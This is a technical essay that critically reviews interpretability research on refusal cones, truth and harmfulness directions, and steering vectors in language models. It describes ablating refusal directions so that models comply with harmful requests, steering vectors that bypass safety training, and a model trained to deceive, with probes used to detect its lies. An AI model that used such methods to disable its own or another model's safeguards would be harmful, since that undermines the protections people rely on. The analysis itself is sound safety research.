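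Most of what Wollschläger and colleagues reported fits the null hypothesis. The basis vectors tended to fail first, and the weakest directions got worse as the dimension rose. The null hypothesis would also explain why refusal was so much easier to induce than to remove. Experimenters can choose the strength of a vector they add, but ablation has no such setting. The search added vectors with the same length as the difference-in-means vector. If that length is more than 2.24 times what is needed to induce refusal along the centre of the cone, every direction in a five-dimensional cone will induce refusal.

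On this account, the dimension of a cone measures how easily ablation disrupts refusal. If a model stops refusing once ablation has removed a quarter of the readout, ablating any edge of a cone will work for cones of up to four dimensions. If the model stops refusing only when half the readout is gone, the limit is two dimensions. The larger Qwen models may therefore support larger cones because their refusals are easier to disrupt, rather than because they contain more mechanisms. Whether the centre of the cone works best is still unknown, because the published results show the spread of success rates but not how success varies with distance from the centre.

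Results from Joad and colleagues give the normalised-sum prediction some support. If their 11 refusal directions share a readout and are otherwise unrelated, the typical cosine of about 0.5 between them implies that each has a cosine of 0.71 with $d$. Ablating one would then remove half the readout, and ablating the normalised average of all 11 would remove 92 per cent. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that Gemma 2 9B had refused, ablating any single direction made the model comply with at most 14 per cent. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised that to 81 per cent. In Llama 3 8B, the single directions reached 14 to 39 per cent and the mixed one 70. Results for single directions varied more in Qwen 7B, from 1 to 74 per cent, compared with 87 for the mixed one. The pattern deserves more trust than the exact figures, because the pooled results for the safety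 direction (2 to 14 per cent) are hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that ablating it sharply reduced safety refusals.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared difference-in-means refusal vectors with vectors trained by two other methods in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each vector they identified a *circuit*, the set of connections between model components that carries its effect. In Gemma, about 10 per cent of the connections, or roughly 900, were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet a circuit found for one vector worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. A shared readout would produce this result, and each vector would need a cosine of only about 0.3 to 0.65 with it. But a circuit of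 900 connections could easily contain more than one readout.

### How many perpendicular vectors fit

The number of perpendicular vectors that can share one readout has a strict limit. Suppose $N$ perpendicular unit vectors each have a cosine of at least $\delta$ with $d$, where $\delta$ is positive. By Pythagoras, the squared components of $d$ along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, which is 1. So

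$$N\delta^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}(d^{\top}b_i)^2 \;\le\; 1, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad N \le \frac{1}{\delta^2}.$$

Up to four perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same direction, up to 11 can have a cosine of 0.3, and up to 100 can have a cosine of 0.1. These limits don't depend on the size of the activation space, as long as it has at least as many dimensions as there are vectors.

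Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved this limit in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* and showed how to reach it. They rotate a set of coordinate axes until their sum points along the target direction, which gives the symmetric arrangement used above. So if a model has one readout, and a search tries to make the worst of $N$ perpendicular vectors as good as possible, its best possible result is a cone centred on that readout.

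Tramèr and colleagues studied small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The gradient of the classifier's error gives the single most damaging direction for each image. From that one gradient, they constructed an average of 44 perpendicular changes per image that each fooled a small network trained on handwritten digits, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of these changes fooled the network 99 per cent of the time. Finding many perpendicular directions that work, even when their mixtures also work, is therefore not evidence of separate mechanisms.

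### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found a more extreme case in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The researcher started with a steering vector that made the model answer in Python code, then trained more vectors, each perpendicular to all the previous ones, to have the same effect on the activations eight layers later. The model's activations have 2,048 coordinates, and the search produced more than 800 vectors that mostly made the model write code, even when asked for bomb-making instructions.

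In the online discussion that followed, one participant proposed that this was a feature of high-dimensional space, arguing that a huge number of perpendicular vectors could reach a cosine of about 0.3 with the "true" code direction. The packing limit allows only 11. A second participant corrected the claim with a more general proof, which allows the vectors to be slightly off perpendicular (cosines of up to 0.01 with one another) and gives a maximum of 23. But when the proof expands the square of the sum of the vectors, it counts each pair once instead of twice. Correcting this error lowers the maximum to 12.

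The participants made the same mistake when they estimated that 800 vectors would fit if their cosines with the code direction were about 0.05. Only 400 would fit, and for 800 the cosine can be no more than $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$.

An overlap that small could still steer the model if the vectors were long enough, because a vector's effect on a readout is its length times its cosine with the readout direction. The original vector had length 7 and the new ones about 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 shifts the readout as much as one of length 7 with a cosine of 0.10. Consistent with this explanation, the new vectors stopped working when the researcher shortened them to length 7. But in 2,048 dimensions, about one random direction in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with any given $d$. If one readout explains all 800 vectors, then about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should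 also make the model write code. This would be easy to test, and a positive result would be surprising.

The average of the first 20 code vectors produced an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first three produced bomb-making instructions in plain prose. Some participants in the discussion took this as evidence against a single linear direction. Another pointed out that averaging $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length divides the length by $\sqrt n$, so an average of eight or more is about as short as the vectors that had already failed. When the researcher multiplied the averages by $\sqrt n$ to restore their length, they produced code again. Rescaling worked less reliably for vectors that made the model invent science problems or drop its safety training.

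The correction answered the objection as stated, but it doesn't establish a single linear readout. If several vectors have the same component along $d$, their average is shorter but keeps that component. A single linear readout therefore predicts that the average should work without rescaling, and it didn't. Hundreds of separate mechanisms, each with its own threshold, don't explain the results any better. In a rescaled average of 20 vectors, each contributes a length of only $20/\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, well below the length at which the vectors failed individually, so the rescaled average should fail too.

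All these results also fit a third possibility, that the model's response depends on how far an activation moves within some large subspace, regardless of direction. The directions that produce the response would then form neither a ray nor a pointed cone. Reversing the sign of half the vectors before combining them would test this, because their effects on a single readout would cancel while the activation would still move the same distance.

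### Vectors that behaviour cannot tell apart

The one-readout model is an extreme case of the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If refusal depends only on $d^{\top}h$, then for refusal, every vector perpendicular to $d$ is in the null space of the sensitivity matrix $J$ (the vectors that $J$ sends to zero). The argument is less clear-cut for the full output. Models have more vocabulary items than activation coordinates, so $J$ can have full rank, and then its null space contains only zero. The practical claim is that many directions have *almost* no effect on the output.

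In the paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They computed steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, and added a random perpendicular vector to each. Classifiers scored the outputs on 100 prompts. They compared the original and altered vectors using Cohen's $d$ (unrelated to the readout), the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. By convention, a value under 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ values ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. In a larger test with 50, most were again below 0.2, but sentiment reached 0.29 in Qwen.

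These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the added vectors had length one while the steering vectors kept the length of the difference in means. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns it by less than six degrees. Under almost any theory, such a small turn should make little difference.

An appendix to the paper reports a fairer test, in which the added vector is as long as the steering vector. It measures changes in the *logits*, the scores from which a model picks its next token, and includes an unsteered baseline. The perpendicular addition moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama, so these additions were not in the null space.

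Venkatesh and Kurapath read the appendix differently, because the perpendicular addition changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector $v$ with a random one of the same length. But replacing $v$ with an unrelated vector of equal length moves the activation $\sqrt 2$ times as far as adding one does. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio of the addition's effect to the replacement's would be $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$, and in Qwen the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because its steering vectors had larger effects than random vectors of the same length.

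Their estimate of the size of the null space has a similar weakness. They counted the directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts, found between 57 and 139, and treated the rest as inert. But a direction can strongly affect the output even if activations vary little along it. And 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions, so they would have classed at least 90 per cent of either model's activation space as inert whatever the model was like.

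The most striking comparison was between vectors from two extraction methods, the difference in means and the main direction of variation. Their cosines ranged from -0.54 to +0.32, yet steering with either vector produced similar scores, with Cohen's $d$ under 0.2 for eight of the ten pairs and at most 0.25. The cosine of -0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions. One explanation is that both vectors work and the difference between them has little effect on the model. Another is that neither vector changed sentiment much. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing steered scores with unsteered ones, but Cohen's $d$ here compares only steered outputs. The experiment that varied steering strength included a strength of zero, but its reported comparison is also between the original and altered vectors.

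The algebra is sound where a null space exists, but the experiments only weakly support the claim that large perpendicular changes make no difference.

### Telling one readout from several

Wollschläger and colleagues have a reply to the one-readout account: in Gemma 2 2B, ablating their independent directions together worked better with each direction added. That would count against a single mechanism if a second vector acting on it could add little, but it can add a good deal if each vector covers only part of the readout. When perpendicular vectors have cosines $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with $d$, ablating all of them removes a share

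$$c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_k^2$$

of an activation along $d$. In the symmetric five-dimensional cone, this rises from 20 per cent to 40, 60, 80 and finally 100. Gains that add up are therefore what one readout predicts too.

The one-readout account has more difficulty explaining one detail of the same experiment. The training made these directions nearly perpendicular to the difference in means. If the difference in means covers a share $c^2$ of the readout, the others together can cover only $1-c^2$. Four of them jointly outperformed the difference in means, so it should cover less than half. But then a direction optimised for ablation, which was free to line up with the readout, should have done much better than the difference in means. In this model it succeeded on 79.9 per cent of requests, compared with 78.6 per cent for the difference in means. Perhaps removing half the readout is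 enough to reach the maximum success rate, but then the four directions shouldn't have been able to beat the difference in means either. The penalty for side effects may have kept the optimised direction away from the readout. If it didn't, several readouts are the simpler explanation, though one small model is weak evidence.

A cleaner test would ablate a single vector instead of all $k$ directions together. If there is one readout, ablating $\sum_i c_i b_i$, scaled to length one, should remove as much as the joint ablation, at least for activations that lie mostly along $d$. The cosines $c_i$ can be estimated, up to a common factor, from how strongly each direction has to be added to induce refusal. If no single vector in the span of the $b_i$ matches the joint ablation, one linear readout is not enough.

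An experimenter could also ablate the centre of a refusal cone and, with it still ablated, search for another vector that works. If the model has only one readout for refusal, the search should fail. Tramèr and colleagues ran a similar check on a digit classifier and found that the best change perpendicular to the gradient did not fool the network. Some refusal vectors perpendicular to the difference in means do work, but this shows only that the difference in means is not the whole readout.

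*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that vectors with the same length and the same cosine with $d$ often have different effects, which a single direction would not predict. It proposes that each prompt has its own central axis, along which steering produces the desired concept, and that the part of a steering vector perpendicular to that axis can help or hinder. Of two vectors equally close to the axis, one can therefore succeed and the other fail on the same prompt. The paper reports evidence of this structure across 100 concepts and several models. If refusal behaves the same way, components perpendicular to $d$ can affect it, although an axis that changes from prompt to prompt doesn't fit a fixed cone any better than it fits a single direction.

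The most persuasive evidence for several readouts would be that ablating one direction stops the model refusing one kind of request but not another, while ablating a second direction does the reverse. The selective effects of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B are partial evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues found that the subspaces that controlled safety refusals did not fully cover refusals ordered by an instruction, such as declining to explain nuclear fission because the prompt said to refuse everything. Even five-dimensional subspaces built specifically for instructed refusals failed to control them reliably. A single readout may therefore be enough for safety refusals, but it is unlikely to account for everything a model declines to do.

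## Truthfulness and harmfulness: two different pictures

A statement is true or false regardless of who makes it, while a speaker is honest when they say what they believe, even if they are mistaken. Harmfulness, in the studies below, is a property of requests and texts. Most experiments on "truthfulness" in language models measure the truth of statements, and only a few include honest statements that are false or dishonest statements that are true.

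In published results, truth has a cone of at least five dimensions in some models, while harmfulness is close to a single direction. Much of this difference comes from how researchers measured each one.

### A cone of truth, or a cone of Yes

Yu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models short statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, and told them to answer Yes if a statement was correct and No if it wasn't. They then reused the gradient search that had found refusal cones, this time to search for vectors that made the model answer Yes to false statements when added and No to true statements when ablated. As with refusal, a third term in the loss penalised changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions.

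For each cone, they sampled 64 directions and measured the *answer-switching rate*, the share of correctly answered statements that the model got wrong after the intervention. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
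| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger models have truth cones of at least five dimensions. The measured success rates depend heavily on the search, as the row for Qwen 2.5 3B shows. The search found a four-dimensional cone that worked 79 per cent of the time, but a two-dimensional cone that worked only 45 per cent of the time. A four-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges is made up of two-dimensional ones, some of which must work about as well as the whole, so the search must have missed better two-dimensional cones.

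The averages may also overstate how well the larger cones work. Yu and colleagues drew each sample's coefficients from a uniform distribution and rescaled the result. If the coefficients ranged from zero to one, the samples are concentrated near the centre of the cone. In five dimensions, the geometry of a cube implies that directions at the centre are sampled about 56 times as densely as directions at the edges. A cone built around a single readout also works best at its centre.

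Yu and colleagues offered a comparison of the basis vectors with the difference-in-means direction as further evidence of extra structure. In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with that direction, and the others had cosines of zero to about eight decimal places. But two unrelated vectors in a space of this size typically have a cosine of around 0.02, positive or negative. The much smaller values here suggest that the procedure forced the later vectors to be perpendicular to the difference in means, in which case these cosines are not evidence about the model.

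The most serious problem is the answer format. "True" and "Yes" go together in every training example, so a vector that makes the model more likely to say Yes to any question would pass both the addition test and the ablation test. It would also pass the retention test, which used tasks such as summarising and rewriting that rarely call for a Yes or a No. The vectors also don't form a cone of honesty, because when Yu and colleagues add one of them to a false statement, the model affirms the statement.

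The format also comes close to building in a single readout. During the search, the model could produce only two tokens, so its answer depended on one number computed from the final activation $h$:

$$\text{answer Yes if}\quad (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})^{\top} h > 0,$$

where $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the output weights for the two tokens. (The normalisation before the output doesn't change the sign if its fixed weights are absorbed into $u$.) Earlier layers may contain several mechanisms that feed into this number, but a cone of vectors that change it can exist without them.

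Yu and colleagues tried other answer words, including "true" and "false", with similar results. When they allowed any output, the steered models occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein". This makes it unlikely that the vectors act on one English token, but all these words still affirm or deny. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a study of injected thoughts, includes one of the missing controls. It steers models while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is No, to see whether steering produces Yes regardless. A more direct control would have the model answer Yes when a statement is false and No when it is true. A truth vector would then push the answer towards No, while a Yes vector would still push it towards Yes.

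Preparing an answer appears to change the direction that researchers measure. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions from plain statements were closely aligned with those from prompts asking whether the statement is correct, unless the prompt also contained an "Answer" cue.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how badly a probe can go wrong because of this kind of ambiguity. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials and always differ on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu also changed the letters standing for 0 and 1 from trial to trial, so that the answer could not be confused with a particular token.

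In a Gemma 2 9B model trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 0.006 is an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable while the model lied, although the second probe had about twice as much training data and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. A truth cone trained only on honest Yes and No answers has the same ambiguity as the ally-trained probe.

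### Negation adds a dimension

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace once the data include negated statements. Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The Sun is a star", failed on statements containing "not". Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The construction starts with a difference in means for each kind of statement:

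$$t_A = \mu_{\text{true, affirmative}} - \mu_{\text{false, affirmative}}, \qquad t_N = \mu_{\text{true, negated}} - \mu_{\text{false, negated}}.$$

The sum $t_A + t_N$ gives a general truth direction, and the difference $t_A - t_N$ gives a polarity direction. Along the polarity direction, truth has opposite effects in affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini's affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

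This result is usually described as a subspace, and it also fits a cone. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was -0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. If each kind of statement is measured from its own midpoint between true and false, true affirmative statements lie along $t_A$ and true negated ones along $t_N$. The conic hull of these two directions is a wedge, and false statements lie in the opposite wedge. We can't tell from four averages whether true statements fill the wedge or only cluster along its two extreme rays.

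### General and specific truth directions

Researchers have disagreed about whether truth directions carry over from one subject to another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specific directions coexist. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two tests that separate truth from honesty. In the first, the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, they tell the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie.

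Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55, close to chance, on both kinds of lie. Probes trained on the pretend-dishonest data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. They apparently tracked whether a statement met the user's expectations, much as a probe in Jayabahu's game can track the prescribed answer. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did well in every domain. A general direction can therefore exist even when training on one domain fails to find it.

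Ordinary angles were a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues compared probe directions $a$ and $b$ using a cosine that takes account of how activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma b}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer between data sets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can look nearly perpendicular because they differ along directions in which activations hardly vary, and still give almost the same scores. A wide angle between probe vectors is therefore weak evidence for a wide cone.

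Ying and colleagues also extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each predicted truth across all domains. They trained a probe on data from all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated. After removing these and other shared directions, they found directions that predicted truth in one domain but were near chance in the others.

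A single component of truth can produce more than one working probe, so finding five perpendicular probes doesn't show that truth has five components. In the earlier example of a single shift of $(1,1)$ with variances of 1 and 9, the best probe is proportional to $(1, 1/9)$ and separates the two class averages by 1.05 standard deviations. Projecting out that direction doesn't remove the whole shift, because the probe and the shift point in different directions. A second, perpendicular probe still separates the averages by 0.30 standard deviations. In a space of thousands of dimensions, one shift could produce more than two such probes.

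Steering experiments give some causal support for the domain-specific directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues steered along each direction while the model compared correct answers with plausible wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are much smaller than the near-total switching in the truth-cone experiments. The two sets of experiments used different models, layers and steering strengths, but we would expect such a gap if changing whether a model outputs Yes is much easier than changing which factual answers it gives higher odds.

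Training can also change the arrangement of truth directions, so a count of truth dimensions in one version of a model may not hold for another. In the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, probes for factual truth scored 0.74 on lies told to please a user, but in the version trained for chat they scored 0.62.

### Does knowledge reduce the number of dimensions?

Vicidomini proposes that truth takes up fewer dimensions when a model has learned the facts. The experiment used pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one statement's activation from the other's, then used a singular value decomposition to find the main direction of the differences. Vicidomini then compared how well this direction and a trained linear probe separated true statements from false ones.

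In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the probe beat the main direction by 0.051 on 45 pairs of familiar facts. The gap was 0.062 on CounterFact, which contains more obscure facts; the model could reproduce about a third of them. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the gap rose to 0.203. Vicidomini attributes the first increase to what the model didn't know and the second to the variety of the material.

The evidence for the knowledge effect is weak. A difference of 0.011 is small when one of the data sets contains only 45 pairs, and Vicidomini's own comparison of 14 models contradicts the claim that the gap shrinks with knowledge within each family. The base version of Gemma 2 2B reproduced 36 per cent of the facts and had a gap of 0.098, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced 34 per cent and had a gap of 0.007. In the Granite family, the model that reproduced more facts had a slightly larger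 gap. Leaving out the full stop at the end of each statement was enough to cut the average gap across six models from 0.094 to 0.016.

The gap also probably doesn't measure the number of dimensions. A linear probe reads only one direction too, so the comparison is between two single directions, one of which was trained to separate the classes. A large gap means that the main direction of the differences works poorly as a probe, which can easily happen when activations vary widely along it. The jump on mixed material suggests that the truth shift varies with the subject, which agrees with Ying and colleagues, but it doesn't show how many dimensions that variation spans.

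### Fifty-five probes for harmfulness

To study harmfulness, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each category of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones. They took the activations from each layer's attention output, where probes worked slightly better than in the residual stream.

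They then stacked the 55 probe vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{55}$. The *effective rank* is the smallest number $K$ of components whose squared singular values make up at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\big).$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was one in every layer except the second-to-last. If the probe vectors have equal lengths, their average squared cosine with one common line is at least 0.95 in those layers, so a typical probe lies within about 13 degrees of that line. By comparison, 11 vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, roughly the pattern that Joad and colleagues found for kinds of refusal, would have an effective rank of 10.

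On this measure, the harmfulness probes point in nearly one direction, but they may partly detect something other than harm. Shah and colleagues appear to have used the same ten harmless prompts for every category, so any consistent difference between those and the harmful prompts, such as style or topic, would push all 55 probes the same way. When they grouped the probe vectors by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. Words that activated the probes included "say", "top" and "stopped". The probes' average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data but 0.65 on data from other sources.

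The single direction also did not contain all the information. Shah and colleagues ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The new probes were again similar to one another, with an effective rank of one at $\tau = 0.84$. By the same argument as for truth, a second set of working probes is compatible with a single underlying shift, but it does show that ablating a probe's direction does not necessarily remove the property. Ablating all 55 directions changed the share of safe answers to harmful requests only from 89 to 91 per cent.

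### Harmfulness without refusal

Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts might represent either harmfulness or the coming refusal. To tell these apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. They then examined activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn.

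Zhao and colleagues found that when a model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, while its hidden state at the end of the prompt resembled those for other accepted requests. They therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

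Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Harmless requests normally produced "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This test reverses the usual link between the property and the words of the answer, a kind of control that the truth-cone experiments lack.

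The harmfulness direction may partly reflect punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the same position and found that in 71 of 75 training runs, it mostly tracked which token ended the instruction. Punctuation alone is unlikely to explain the answers in Zhao and colleagues' reversed task, but it could distort comparisons of angles. *HARC* (2026) nonetheless builds on the separation by fine-tuning models to couple the two directions, so that jailbreaks cannot easily suppress them.

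Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This finding and the 55 nearly parallel probes can both hold, because probe vectors discount directions in which activations scatter widely. Suppose one kind of harm shifts activations by $(3,0)$ and another by $(3,3)$, with the same scatter as before, 1 and 9. The shifts are 45 degrees apart, but the best probes are proportional to $(3,0)$ and $(3,1/3)$, which are only about 6 degrees apart. Nearly identical probes can therefore detect a fairly wide cone of activations.

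The two studies may be measuring different properties. If a model refuses because it registers a request as harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction should make it comply more often. But when Shah and colleagues subtracted their dominant direction in Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers nearly disappeared. Their direction may represent harmful content in the text the model is producing, rather than a judgment about the request.

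### Rank cannot tell a cone from a subspace

Even a perfect measurement of rank would leave the shape open. Singular values depend on the vectors $w_i$ only through the sum

$$\sum_i w_i w_i^{\top},$$

which stays the same if any $w_i$ changes sign, because the two minus signs cancel. Vicidomini uses this fact to show that the main truth axis doesn't depend on which statement in each pair is labelled true. But sign is exactly what separates a cone from a subspace.

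For example, the arrows $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and their sum $(2,1)$ from the sheet of paper have the 45-degree wedge as their conic hull. If the third arrow is reversed to $(-2,-1)$, the three arrows surround the origin and their conic hull is the entire sheet. The singular values are identical in both cases, and the first component accounts for 95.1 per cent of the total. By the criterion that Shah and colleagues used, both sets therefore have an effective rank of one, despite their different conic hulls.

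High rank does not distinguish a cone from a full subspace either, because five perpendicular vectors have rank five whether a behaviour uses only their non-negative combinations or all of them. For the truth vectors, testing mixtures with opposite signs would help to tell the two apart. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two edges of a truth cone arranged symmetrically around one readout, then $b_1 + b_2$ has a strong component along the readout and $b_1 - b_2$ has none, so ablating the difference should have much less effect than ablating the sum. If every direction in the subspace works, the two ablations should be about equally effective. Yu and colleagues sampled only non-negative mixtures, so their switching rates cannot show whether the truth vectors form a cone or a full subspace.

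## Recovering the extreme rays of a cone from data

Experimenters build refusal cones and stacks of probe vectors from directions they have trained. Another approach is to search the activations themselves for a few whose non-negative combinations reproduce all the others. If such activations exist, they lie on the extreme rays of the cone of activations. This method depends on the signs of the coefficients, so unlike singular values, it can distinguish a cone from a subspace.

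### The factorisation problem

Put $n$ activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, with one row for each of their $m$ coordinates. The task is to choose $k$ of these columns, collect them in a matrix $W$, and find a matrix $H$ of coefficients such that

$$X \approx WH, \qquad H \ge 0.$$

Column $j$ of $H$ lists how much of each chosen activation is needed to rebuild activation $j$. The chosen activations are the *anchors*.

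This problem is called separable non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). In ordinary NMF, the columns of $W$ can be any non-negative vectors. Gillis (2017) explains in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem becomes much easier if the columns of $W$ are among the data points, because the task is then to find the extreme rays of the data's conic hull. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to select data points for $W$ and then fit $H$ by constrained least squares. The fitting is routine, and the methods differ in how they select the points.

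Many of these methods come from hyperspectral imaging, in which a camera records each pixel's brightness at 100 or more wavelengths. If a pixel covers both grass and road, its spectrum is roughly a weighted average of theirs. An anchor is a pixel that contains only one material. The equivalent for refusal would be a prompt that gives the model only one reason to refuse.

The coordinates of an activation can be negative without causing a problem. In imaging, $W$ is non-negative only because its columns are pixels, whose brightness can't be negative. Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that their method doesn't need non-negative data. Only $H$ has to be non-negative, because a conic hull allows only non-negative coefficients.

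On its own, however, a non-negative $H$ is a very weak requirement. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, studied the version of the problem in which $W$ can contain any vectors at all. Suppose $p$ vectors $a_1, \dots, a_p$ reproduce the data with coefficients of either sign. Add one more vector,

$$a_{p+1} = -(a_1 + \dots + a_p).$$

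The $p+1$ vectors now sum to zero, so an experimenter can add the same amount to all of a data point's coefficients, without changing the point, until none is negative. Any activations that span five dimensions therefore fit exactly into a "cone" with six rays, although that cone may be the entire five-dimensional subspace. A good fit with non-negative coefficients is not evidence for a cone unless the rays also have to be data points.

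### Turning the cone into a polytope

Two activations on the same ray can have very different lengths, and some methods mistake a long mixture for an anchor. To prevent this, choose a vector $g$ that has a positive inner product with every data point, and divide each point by that inner product:

$$y_j = \frac{x_j}{g^{\top}x_j}.$$

Every rescaled point satisfies $g^{\top}y_j = 1$, so all of them lie on one flat surface that cuts across the cone. The cross-section is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle, and its corners are the points where the extreme rays cross the surface. If $x_j = \sum_i h_{ij} w_i$, then

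$$y_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\frac{w_i}{g^{\top}w_i}, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij}\,g^{\top}w_i}{g^{\top}x_j}.$$

The coefficients $c_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to one. Conic combinations of the anchors have become weighted averages of the corners.

A suitable $g$ exists only if all the data lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Gillis and Kumar check this with a linear program that looks for a $g$ with $g^{\top}x_j \ge 1$ for every non-zero data point. No such $g$ exists for $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, because the first two points require both coordinates of $g$ to be positive and the third requires their sum to be negative. The conic hull of these three points is the whole plane. The linear program also tests whether the conic hull is pointed, because for non-zero data $g$ exists exactly when it is.

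The test is only informative if there are enough data points for the number of dimensions. If the activations are linearly independent, the equations $g^{\top}x_j = 1$ have a solution. A set of 128 activations with 4,096 coordinates each will therefore normally pass, and all 128 will be extreme rays, regardless of what the model encodes. The test is much harder to pass with many points in few dimensions. For example, ten random directions in a plane all fall on one side of some line through the origin only about 2 per cent of the time.

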